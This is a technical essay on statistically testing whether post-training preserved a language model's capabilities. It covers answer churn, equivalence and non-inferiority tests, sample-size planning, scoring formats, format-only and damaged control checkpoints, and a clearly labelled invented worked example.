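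With accuracy a₀ before training and a₁ after, they estimate the forgetting due to chance as the share of lucky guesses before, times the share of wrong answers after:

chance forgetting = (1 − a₀) / (k − 1) × (1 − a₁)

They subtract this from the observed forgetting and set any negative result to zero. The formula for chance gains is the same, so the correction normally does not alter the net change.

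The paper's example is a fall from 80% to 70% on four-option questions. If no question improved, the observed forgetting is 10 points. The part due to chance is 0.20 / 3 × 0.30 = 0.02, or 2 points, which leaves 8. The paper gives "about 6%", which doesn't follow from its formula. If some questions did improve, more than 10% of questions must have got worse, and the corrected figure would be above 8 points.

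The correction assumes that guesses are random and that a question the model had to guess before training is no more likely than any other to be wrong afterwards. Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options, and training changes nothing. It scores 70% both times. It guesses correctly before training and incorrectly afterwards on 0.40 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 7.5% of the questions, but the formula subtracts only 0.10 × 0.30, or 3 points. The other 4.5 points would be wrongly counted as forgetting.

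Real models also don't guess at random, which causes an error in the opposite direction. When a model lacks the knowledge to answer a question, it often ranks the same option highest each time. A guess that was right by chance is then likely to be right again, so fewer answers change by chance than the formula predicts. Without repeated measurements, it is hard to tell which error is larger, so the corrected figures are rough estimates of how much knowledge the model gained and lost.

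### Churn without any training

Results on single questions can change between runs of the same model. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct repeatedly on 25,282 questions, always taking the most probable token. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of the results changed when they reran the same command or switched the software, hardware or number of processors. Rounding differences are enough to cause such changes. When they sampled at a temperature of 0.3 on MMLU-Pro, about 20% of the results changed from run to run.

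Harmon and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.6, so noise must explain some of their churn. The noise can't be equally large for every model, because INTELLECT-2 and its starting checkpoint differed so little. Likelihood scoring has no sampling noise, so its churn is easier to interpret. Apart from near-ties, that churn reflects a real change in how the model ranks the options, although the cause may be format rather than knowledge.

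Sampling each question several times helps to separate noise from change. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times each, at two versions of a Llama chat model and two of a Qwen one:

| | Llama 3 to 3.1 (8B) | Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in average accuracy | +1.6 points | +2.8 points |
| Questions with a "reliable" change | 21.3% | 28.0% |
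| Subject that got worse | Physics | Law |

Cacioli borrowed the test for a reliable change from clinical psychology, where it is used to decide whether a single patient has improved. The test divides the change in a question's accuracy by one standard error for the whole benchmark. Questions that a model always or never gets right lower that standard error, which makes the test too lenient for the other questions. For example, a change from five to seven right answers out of ten counts as reliable, but a model with a steady 50% chance of answering the question correctly would show a change at least that large about half the time.

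Cacioli's counts of changed questions for Llama are also inconsistent, with 426 in one place and 591 in another. Larger shifts are harder to attribute to noise. About 15% of all questions moved by at least four answers in ten between the Llama versions, using the lower count, and about 24% did between the Qwen versions. Many questions therefore seem to have really changed, even though the overall gain was small. But these comparisons are between successive releases, which can differ in more than post-training.

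One answer per question does not reliably show which questions changed. In the Llama comparison, single answers at temperature zero missed 179 of the 425 changes that repeated sampling had identified. Of the 329 changes they showed, 83 were within the noise by Cacioli's test.

Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, measured models before and after post-training and estimated the noise in the measurements. They used reinforcement learning to teach models to decide whether to attempt a question or pass it to a stronger model. For each mathematics question, they drew five attempts and labelled it solvable if any was right. Across eight mathematics and coding settings, 4.5% of such labels changed after training. Remeasuring an unchanged model would have changed about 5.4%.

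So this training caused no churn detectable in this test. The test was mild because the reward concerned only the decision to attempt a question, and a penalty kept the model near its starting point. Supervised fine-tuning on the decisions alone did far more damage, leaving on average a third of the original performance in mathematics and a fifth in science. The "solvable" label also misses some changes, because a question keeps it even if the model goes from five correct attempts to one.

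*Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that earlier checkpoints had solved between 6.4% and 56.1% of the problems that Qwen2.5 models failed at the end of fine-tuning. These are shares of the final errors, not of all problems, and looking at many checkpoints inflates them. A model that solves a problem on one attempt in ten has a 57% chance of solving it at least once over eight checkpoints, with one attempt at each, even if its ability doesn't change.

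### Testing for a difference

Churn also determines how precisely a benchmark can measure the net change. Score each question +1 if the model gained it, −1 if it lost it and 0 otherwise. The average of these values is the net change. The square of each value is 1 exactly when the result changed, so the average square is the churn. When the net change is small, its standard error is therefore close to:

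standard error = √(churn / n)

However easy or hard a benchmark is, it needs more questions when a larger share of answers switch between right and wrong from one checkpoint to the other. Both checkpoints answer the same questions, so treating their scores as independent would usually overstate the error.

To look for a loss, Kübler and colleagues use a version of McNemar's test, which is designed for paired results like these. It ignores the questions on which the checkpoints agree. If neither checkpoint is better, each changed question is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, like a coin toss. In the invented table, 68 of the 138 changed questions are losses. Chance alone would produce at least that many about 60% of the time, so there is no sign of a loss.

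The test can detect small effects. A version of Llama-3.1-8B compressed to use less memory lost 0.79 points of average accuracy, with a churn of 9.0%. Under the test, the probability of a drop that large by chance was about 0.00002. Another compressed version had nearly the same churn, 8.7%, but no loss of accuracy, so high churn alone is not evidence that a model has become worse overall.

### Why finding no difference does not show equality

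A test can also miss a real change because it has too few questions. Suppose that after post-training, a model gets 20 of 198 questions wrong that it used to get right, and 20 others right that it used to get wrong. The net change is zero, but the standard error is about 3.2 percentage points. If post-training had truly lowered accuracy by four points, a test of this size would miss the loss about two times in three.

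*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) studies reinforcement learning on code. Over 2,400 training steps, a model's recall of information in its prompt fell from 59% to 51%, while a probe of its internal activations showed no significant trend. The paper correctly states that the lack of a significant trend does not prove the encoded information stayed constant.

Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. Before the test, the evaluator fixes an equivalence margin, the largest difference that will still count as no change. Two one-sided tests follow, each with a 5% error rate. One tries to rule out a loss as large as the margin and the other a gain as large as the margin. Only if both succeed can the evaluator call the scores equivalent. This amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval for the net change lies entirely within the margin:

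net change ± 1.6449 × √(churn / n)

For the invented table, the interval runs from −1.7 to +2.1 points. With a margin of two points, the result rules out a loss of that size but not an equally large gain, so the scores narrowly fail the equivalence test. A developer who only wants to show that a capability did not decline can test for a loss alone, using a non-inferiority test, if they chose that test in advance.

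### How many questions a claim needs

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives a formula for planning an equivalence test:

n = (1.6449 + 0.8416)² × churn / margin²

The first number sets the 5% error rate, and the second is meant to give an 80% chance of passing if the true difference is zero. With 14% churn and a margin of two points, the formula gives 0.14 × 6.18 / 0.0004, or 2,164 questions. With 25% churn, it gives about 3,860. Ignoring the pairing would have raised the 2,164 to 7,727.

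The chance of passing is actually lower than Singh states. The formula gives each of the two tests a 20% chance of failing, and they don't fail together, so both succeed only 60% of the time. Replacing 0.8416 with 1.2816 restores the intended 80%. The original formula is correct for a test that only has to rule out a loss. These are the approximate numbers of questions for an 80% chance of passing when the true difference is zero:

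| Churn | To rule out a loss of 2 points | To show a difference within 2 points either way | To rule out a loss of 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 770 | 1,070 | 3,090 |
| 14% | 2,160 | 3,000 | 8,660 |
| 20% | 3,090 | 4,280 | 12,370 |
| 25% | 3,860 | 5,350 | 15,460 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of questions needed. A small true loss also increases the number, because the true loss is then closer to the margin. If post-training lowers the score by one point, ruling out a two-point loss takes as many questions as ruling out a one-point loss when there is no true loss.

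Solving the formula for the margin gives the smallest margin that a benchmark can support. With 198 questions and 20% churn, this margin is 2.4865 × √(0.20 / 198), or about 7.9 points, and 9.3 points for the full equivalence test. At the same churn, all 14,042 MMLU questions are enough to rule out an average loss of about 0.9 points. The full MMLU is therefore large enough for most claims about its average, but claims about a single subject or a subset of a few hundred questions need much wider margins.

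Passing the test shows only that the scores are close. If a model loses knowledge but improves enough at choosing letters to offset the loss, adding questions will only make the misleading result more precise. A control checkpoint trained only on the format can help reveal this.

### What published equivalence claims report

Singh applied the formula in an audit of compressed models, most of them quantized. The audit used public records of 1,707 comparisons, each between a compressed model and its original on one task. The models had 1.3 billion to 405 billion parameters. Median churn was 12.0%, about five times the median net change of 2.2 points.

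In 145 comparisons the two scores were identical, but in 128 of these the models got different questions right. In the most extreme case, an MMLU subject with 198 questions, the compressed model lost 34 correct answers and gained 34 others, so a third of the results changed while accuracy stayed the same. Singh warns that this case is far from typical. The median churn among the 145 comparisons was 7.2%.

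Newer compression methods caused less churn than those of 2023 (a median of 4.8% compared with 13.7%), but the ratio of churn to net change stayed at about five. In 69% of the older comparisons and 78% of the newer ones, the data showed neither a significant difference nor equivalence within two points, and many of these tests were small.

Singh also examined claims in research papers, model descriptions and software documentation that a compressed model was as good as its original. Of 17 claims, 16 met the audit's criteria. None of these had a margin declared in advance, and none came with the question-by-question results needed to check the claim. Ten used only words such as "negligible", while the other six gave a measured result, which is not a margin because a margin must be set before the test.

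Sample size was a smaller problem. Eleven claims came with enough information for Singh to assess, and ten of them had used enough questions for a two-point margin by the audit's formula. The eleventh used 1,838 questions against an estimated need of 2,010, and would have had enough if the estimate of churn had been slightly lower. The formula's lower chance of passing also applies to these estimates, and Singh had to infer the churn from similar models. The audit identifies information that readers needed and didn't get, but it doesn't show that any claim is false, and 16 claims are too few to show how common the omissions are.

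The audit's churn figures may be too low for planning a test of post-training. The 14% in the example is the median for compressed models on MMLU, and compression is meant to preserve a model's behavior, while post-training is meant to change it. For Qwen2.5-14B, the forgetting and gains reported by Harmon and colleagues add up to 16.9% after the correction for guessing. Without that correction, the total would be roughly 20%, assuming all the questions had four options. An evaluator who planned for 14% churn would use about 2,160 questions, but ruling out a two-point loss at 20% churn takes about 3,090.

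Even 20% is a provisional figure for likelihood scoring, because Harmon and colleagues measured written answers. Changing the evaluation settings can also add churn. In a small experiment on one unchanged model, Singh found that this caused between 0.84 and 1.59 times as much churn as quantization did. If a base model gets plain text and its post-trained version gets a chat template, the template will cause some of the churn between them, and the benchmark needs enough questions to allow for that too.

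## How to test a claim that capability was retained

To show that post-training left a capability intact, evaluators need more than a large enough benchmark. They also have to separate changes in ability from changes in format, and find out whether their test would have detected a real loss. A full protocol has eight steps:

1. State the capability, the margin and the decision rule.
2. Check that every scoring path works on both checkpoints.
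3. Score the same questions by letter, by cloze and from written answers.
4. Record the option mass and the share of unreadable answers.
5. Put equal effort into eliciting the ability from both checkpoints.
6. Test whether any loss is smaller than the margin.
7. Run the same test on control checkpoints whose true change is known.
8. Release the result for every question.

Researchers have tried most of these steps separately. No published retention test appears to combine them all, and step 7 is the rarest.

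### Stating the claim before the test

The claim that a model kept its general abilities is too vague to test, partly because gains in one ability can offset losses in another. When *How2Everything* trained OLMo-3-7B-Think to write how-to instructions, the model's average over 12 other benchmarks rose by 1.05 points, but its scores fell by 2.45 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and by 2.3 on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles.

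A testable claim specifies the ability, the conditions and the margin, for example, "With the prompt our customers get, the model's accuracy on chemistry questions falls by at most 2 percentage points after post-training." This claim is about performance in use. To test a claim about knowledge in the weights, evaluators would give each checkpoint the prompt that works best for it and perhaps a little training.

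The margin should depend on how much harm a loss would do. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, used a margin of 10 points to compare 12 models' scores in the two languages. All 12 passed, although a test for differences found significant gaps of up to 4.8 points in four of them. Both results can be correct because a real gap can be smaller than the margin. A reader who considers 4 points important can reject the margin and use the published gaps instead.

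Evaluators also need to fix the decision rule in advance. Singh first found that one of 12 assessable equivalence claims rested on too few questions. The count rose to five under a different reading of the audit's rule about margins, then fell to four after a further ruling. Singh later withdrew the different reading, and the final count was one of 11. Singh disclosed every change, so readers can see how much the result depended on interpreting one clause.

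With a margin of 2 points, the claim passes if the whole 90% confidence interval for the change in accuracy lies above −2. If the whole interval lies below −2, the test has shown a loss that matters. If the interval includes −2, the result is unresolved. Evaluators can use a pilot run to estimate churn and then calculate how many questions they need.

### Checking the scoring paths

Verma recommends inspecting a small sample by hand for each new model family. A hundred questions would have been plenty to reveal the fault that left Qwen3-14B at 21.1% on MMLU. For letter scoring, evaluators check whether the model puts a letter at the scored position. For cloze scoring, they check where the tokenizer splits the options and whether the measured change holds under different normalisations. For written answers, they read replies, count those that hit the length limit, and score the replies against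 a deliberately wrong answer key.

Both checkpoints should run on the same software. Verma cites a survey by Pape and colleagues in which one reasoning model's GSM8K accuracy varied by 16.6 points across five programs for running models, with the same weights and prompts.

The two models also have to answer the same questions. Singh found public records in which a compressed model and its original had no questions in common, even though readers could compare their published scores. Singh's audit compared a digital fingerprint of each full prompt and excluded comparisons in which fewer than 99% of the fingerprints matched. A base model and a chat model may need different prompts, so when testing the effects of post-training, the fingerprint should cover only the question, the options and the answer key.

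### What to record

Evaluators test each checkpoint on every question with letter scoring, with cloze scoring, and by having it write an answer without the options shown. On a smaller sample, they also have it write an answer with the options shown, and count how often the written letter matches the highest-scoring letter. For letter scoring, they record the median option mass and the share of questions on which it is low.

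For written answers, the share of unreadable replies limits how precise a claim can be. If 3% of replies are unreadable at each checkpoint, the difference between their scores is uncertain by up to 3 points in either direction, which is too much for a 2-point margin. *Same Answer, New Box* accepted comparisons when its extractor could read at least half of each model's replies and the rates were within 20 points of each other. Those limits may be good enough for dividing up a gain of 22.5 points, but a retention test needs much stricter ones.

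The paper counts an unreadable reply as wrong for either model, because an extractor that could skip questions might raise a model's accuracy by skipping the hard ones. It also recommends reading the saved replies with a second extractor. Doing so reduced the average gain from 22.5 points to 4.0 for four 7-billion-parameter pairs of base and trained models, but almost all of the gain remained for a 32-billion-parameter pair. A second extractor can also fail. On a pair of Llama-3.1-8B models, it showed a 19-point loss because training had moved the answers to places it did not read.

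### Equal elicitation effort

Giving both checkpoints the same prompt is not always fair, because leaving out solved examples puts a base model at a disadvantage, while including them can lower a chat model's score.

*OraclePhys* (2026) encountered both problems with models fine-tuned on structural mechanics. The test required a ranking, but some models had never produced one in training, and two fine-tuned models scored below the base model. Adding two worked examples to every prompt removed both deficits and barely changed the base model's score. The same examples lowered the score of a model that had been trained on rankings, probably because its training prompts had contained no examples.

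A fairer approach tries the same list of prompts on both checkpoints and keeps the best prompt for each. The list might include plain text with five examples, the chat template with and without examples, and a request for full working. The final scores have to come from new questions, because choosing the prompt with the highest score favors prompts that scored well by chance. If four prompts each have a true accuracy of 70% and independent errors, the highest of their scores on 200 questions will be about 3 points too high on average.

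Light training is a stronger form of elicitation. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* trained every model first on one solved example, then on the benchmark's questions, treating the model's own majority answers as correct. Before this training, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored an average of 27 points higher than their base model, but afterwards the gap nearly disappeared. The 27-point figure comes largely from the papers that introduced the models, so differences in evaluation may account for part of it. Models trained on the output of a stronger model kept an advantage, which suggests that the method doesn't simply make all models equal.

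The result can also depend on the training data. In the paper, accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16% across datasets after supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, while changing the solved example used in the reinforcement learning method made a difference of less than 1%. Evaluators who use training to elicit a capability should therefore choose the data in advance and use the same data for both checkpoints.

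If a model needs extra training to match its old score, its users have still lost something.

### A checkpoint that learned only the format

A format-only checkpoint estimates how much a score changes when a model learns only a new way of answering. One way to make it is to have the base model answer training questions, rewrite those answers in the style of the post-trained model, and train the base model on the result. The rewriting keeps the wrong answers, so the training data contains only answers the base model already gave. The questions should come from outside the benchmark.

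The control is useful only if it resembles the real post-trained model in its option mass, opening words, reply length and answer format. Even then, the control's knowledge may change slightly, since any further training can disturb the weights. Evaluators can check for such a change by eliciting written answers with a strong prompt.

No published retention test appears to include such a checkpoint. In the closest experiment, cited in *Same Answer, New Box*, Shao and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B just for putting something in an answer box. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 13.8 points, about half the gain from rewarding correct answers. This shows how large the effect of format can be, but the reward may have changed more than the format, and the test scored written answers rather than likelihoods.

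*How2Everything* tested retention indirectly, by comparing the gains from post-training OLMo 3 7B at different stages of its initial training. Supervised fine-tuning added 3.4 to 5.4 points at every stage. Reinforcement learning added 3.6 points when initial training was 10% complete and 20.3 points when it was finished.

The growing gain is good evidence that format isn't the whole explanation, but it doesn't show how much of the 20.3 points came from format. A weak model may also be slower to learn a format, or its answers may be too poor for better formatting to help. Training the final base model on format alone would have given a direct estimate.

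An early checkpoint from the real training run might serve as a substitute that takes little extra compute. *WildSci* (2026) trained a model on multiple-choice science questions and tracked its replies on MMLU-Pro. The share with a readable answer reached 89% by step 5 and about 95% by step 20, while accuracy kept rising. The step-20 checkpoint had therefore learned most of the format, but had probably started to learn other things too.

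### Checkpoints damaged by known amounts

Running a test on damaged checkpoints shows whether it can detect a loss, but damage to the weights doesn't reduce ability predictably. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) overwrote eight rows of one matrix in a 27-billion-parameter model at three strengths. On 24 easy problems, the two weaker versions did about as well as the intact model, and only the strongest damage broke it.

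*Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) added random noise to all the weights of an OLMo3-7B checkpoint. The checkpoint's pooled score on six benchmarks fell by 3.9 points at the lower noise level and by 20.5 points at double that level. The paper then tested a low-compute method of predicting scores on these noisy checkpoints, and it predicted falls of 1.2 and 6.0 points. The method ranked the two checkpoints correctly but detected only about 30% of each loss. A retention test that relied on such predictions could miss a loss well above a 2-point margin.

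Evaluators therefore have to measure the damage with something other than the score they are checking, such as well-elicited written answers to separate questions.

The clearest example of damage that a likelihood score nearly missed comes from work on making models smaller. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed a quarter of the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and retrained it on replies from the intact model. In this table, the last column is the new score as a share of the old one:

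| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Score retained |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Nothing in writing (scored by likelihood) | 98.4% |
| GSM8K | Solve grade-school math problems | 75.8% |
| HumanEval+ | Complete short programs | 63.4% |
| MBPP+ | Write short programs from a description | 39.0% |

The model lost about 1 point on MMLU, but its GSM8K accuracy fell from 79.3% to 60.1%. The damage went beyond style. In a separate experiment, training a pruned version of the model on worked GSM8K solutions raised its accuracy from 0.9% to 51.5%, still far below the original model's.

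The tests in the table differ in both questions and scoring, so the table doesn't show that likelihood scoring was at fault. Shrestha and colleagues also gave their models simple sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 and looked only at the first token of the answer. On this test, the retrained Llama fell from about 60% to 50%, so token probabilities could reveal the damage when the questions required arithmetic. MMLU can also detect this kind of damage. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct kept only 54.5% of its MMLU score after the same pruning and retraining, so sensitivity measured on one model may not apply to another.

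Planted facts would give better control over the size of a loss. A developer could train a base model on 2,000 invented facts and a second copy on all but 100 of them. After the same post-training, the second copy should recall 5% fewer of the facts. Studies of forgetting already use invented people in a similar way. But post-training may remove recently planted facts more easily than facts that appeared many times in the initial training data.

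The damaged checkpoints must also go through the format change, or the test will look more sensitive than it is.

### Estimating false alarms and misses

With both kinds of control, the two error rates are simple shares:

false-alarm rate = format-only checkpoints that fail the test / all format-only checkpoints

miss rate = damaged checkpoints that pass the test / all damaged checkpoints

An unresolved result counts as a failure here, because the developer could not make the claim.

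Kübler and colleagues came closest to measuring these rates. Their method flagged none of four reruns of an unchanged Llama model and all three models compressed to 4 bits. A rule that ignores losses of up to 2 points would have missed two of the compressed models, which had lost 1.73 and 0.87 points.

The third had lost 39 points, apparently because of a bug in the software that ran it. A spot check in another program found a much smaller loss, which is a good reason to verify the damage independently. The reruns also used the same format, so they can't show how often a new format would cause a false alarm.

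Four runs are too few in any case. If none of n controls raises an alarm, the true rate could still be as high as this, with 95% confidence:

highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a test classifies every control correctly, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is 53% with four controls and 26% with ten. Lowering the bound to 5% takes 59 controls. Controls trained with the same recipe but different random seeds resemble each other, so evaluators can learn less from them about other recipes.

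*Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) offers weaker evidence that an equivalence test can fail when it should. With a margin of 5 points and 635 paired results, a system built on GPT-5.3-chat passed as equivalent to GPT-5.2, while the best system built on GPT-4.1 would have needed a margin of 12 points. Low statistical power was already an unlikely explanation for a pass, because it makes an equivalence test harder to pass. The paper nonetheless uses this contrast to argue that a pass reflects real parity and not low power. The comparison can't give an error rate because the true differences between these models are unknown.

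### Reading the pattern of results

The three scores together narrow down the explanations but rarely leave only one. "Written" means written answers without the options shown.

| Letter | Cloze | Written | Explanations still open | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | Down | Unreadable or cut-off replies, refusals, shorter working, weaker recall or reasoning | Regrade the replies, then ask for full working |
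| Up | Steady | Steady | Better handling of letters, learned cues in the options | Compare with format-only checkpoints, and test the options without the question |
| Down | Steady | Steady | Worse handling of letters, no letter at the scored position | Check the option mass and prefill the reply |
| Steady | Down | Steady | Changed wording or confidence, offset by better handling of letters | Try other normalisations |
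| Down | Down | Down | Erased knowledge, deep suppression, a faulty template | Supply the answer in a passage, then try a controlled recovery test |
| Steady | Steady | Steady | Retained ability, losses offset by gains, questions that miss the loss | Look at each subject and at the damaged checkpoints |

"Steady" should mean that the score passed the test, not merely that the change was insignificant.

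### An invented example, from counts to verdict

Suppose a developer trains a model for customer service and claims that, with the usual prompt, it answers factual questions at most 2 points worse than before, and that the knowledge in its weights is also within 2 points of its earlier level. The numbers here are invented. The checkpoints from before and after training answer the same 4,000 questions. For the last row, each checkpoint gets the prompt that works best for it and the same light additional training.

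| Scoring | Right before | Right after | Lost | Gained | Change in points | 90% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 2,800 | 2,812 | 284 | 296 | +0.3 | −0.7 to +1.3 | Pass |
| Cloze | 1,960 | 1,844 | 402 | 286 | −2.9 | −4.0 to −1.8 | Unresolved |
| Written, usual prompt | 2,080 | 1,896 | 424 | 240 | −4.6 | −5.7 to −3.5 | Loss |
| Written, after elicitation | 2,220 | 2,176 | 300 | 256 | −1.1 | −2.1 to −0.1 | Unresolved |

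For the letter score, churn is (284 + 296) / 4,000, or 14.5%. The standard error is √(0.145 / 4,000), or 0.60 points, and the interval extends 1.645 standard errors on each side of +0.3.

The letter score shows no obvious fault. The median option mass is 0.98 before training and 0.97 after, and on a sample of 500 questions the highest-scoring letter nearly always matches the written one. Unreadable replies don't explain the drop in written answers. With the usual prompt, software could not read 40 of the later checkpoint's replies. Even if all 40 were right, the score would still fall by 3.6 points, and the interval for the change would lie at or below −2.5.

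The developer then tests ten format-only checkpoints and ten checkpoints with a verified loss of 5 points:

| | Letter | Cloze | Written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format-only checkpoints that pass | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Damaged checkpoints that pass | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The letter test misses seven of the ten damaged checkpoints, and gains from learning the format may be hiding the damage. Letter scores rise by 3.1 points on average in the format-only checkpoints, so a rise of only 0.3 looks more like a loss. If the developer was 80% confident of retention beforehand, passing the letter test should raise that only to about 85%. With just ten damaged checkpoints, the true miss rate could be anywhere from 35% to 93%.

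The cloze test has the opposite weakness. Every damaged checkpoint fails it, but so do four of the ten that learned only the format, so an unresolved result is weak evidence that capability was lost.

The developer has to withdraw the first claim, because customers will get noticeably worse answers. The second claim remains undecided because, although elicitation recovered most of the loss, the interval extends just beyond −2. If the true loss is 1.1 points, the developer would need about 10,600 questions for an 80% chance of passing. If the developer had reported only the letter score, it would have claimed full retention for the same two checkpoints.

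### Cost

The controls take most of the compute. If a written answer takes 300 tokens, the two checkpoints in the example generate 2.4 million tokens for one round of 4,000 questions. The 20 controls generate 24 million, and they also have to be trained. Training only a small set of added weights takes less compute, and it works for the controls as long as it produces the same change in format as the real post-training.

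Another way to reduce computation is to drop questions whose results rarely change. Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times on MMLU-Pro with some randomness and removed the questions it always got right or always got wrong. This nearly halved the benchmark and kept between 86% and 89% of the questions whose results changed under two kinds of model compression. Dropping these questions is riskier for post-training, because a model can forget a fact it used to get right every time, and the shorter test would no longer include the question about it.

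A developer who lacks the resources for controls can still run the rest of the protocol. The claim should then be only about the scores, since nobody knows how large a loss of capability the test would have missed.

### Models behind a commercial service

Outsiders often can't run the full protocol on a hosted model, because many services don't disclose token probabilities. A service that lists the most probable tokens at each position gives partial access. An answer letter missing from the list is no more probable than the last token on it, but evaluators can't rank two missing letters.

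Evaluators could also estimate the probability of each answer letter by sampling many replies and counting the opening letters. But if only 1% of replies start with an answer letter, it takes about 10,000 samples to collect 100 letters for one question. Cloze scoring is harder still because it needs the probability of text that the evaluator supplies, and a list of the model's most probable tokens doesn't provide that probability.

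Written answers are then the only practical option. In the audit by Berriche and colleagues, the median gap between likelihood and written scores was 2.8 points, but the largest was 40.9. An outsider therefore can't assume that a developer's likelihood score for a hosted model matches the model's written score.

Outsiders also usually lack the checkpoint from before post-training, so only the developer or someone it gives access to can run a before-and-after test. Outsiders can compare two released versions of a model, but those may differ in more than post-training.

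### Published reporting standards

Existing standards cover much of the record-keeping. Singh asks researchers to declare a margin in advance, run a paired test at that margin, and report churn alongside the net change, the number of questions used and required, and the result for every question. *Same Answer, New Box* asks them to name the extractor, report how many of the base model's replies it could read, and score the saved replies again with a second extractor. Its survey of recent releases found 17 results on multiple-choice benchmarks outside the training domain, of which 13 came from written answers, one came from likelihoods, and three had no stated scoring method.

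Verma's list covers the scoring path in the most detail. It includes the checkpoint, tokenizer, template, solved examples and their order, scored position, normalisation, software version and random seed. Berriche and colleagues call for reference software that anyone can run and for routine reporting of invalid answers.

Singh's five requirements make a claim checkable, but they don't establish that the test could have detected a loss. The pruned Llama model, for example, lost about 1 point on MMLU but a quarter of its score on grade-school math. If its churn on the full MMLU were 15%, the interval for its MMLU change would run from roughly −1.6 to −0.6 points. A developer could declare a 2-point margin, pass the test with this model, publish every answer and meet all five requirements.
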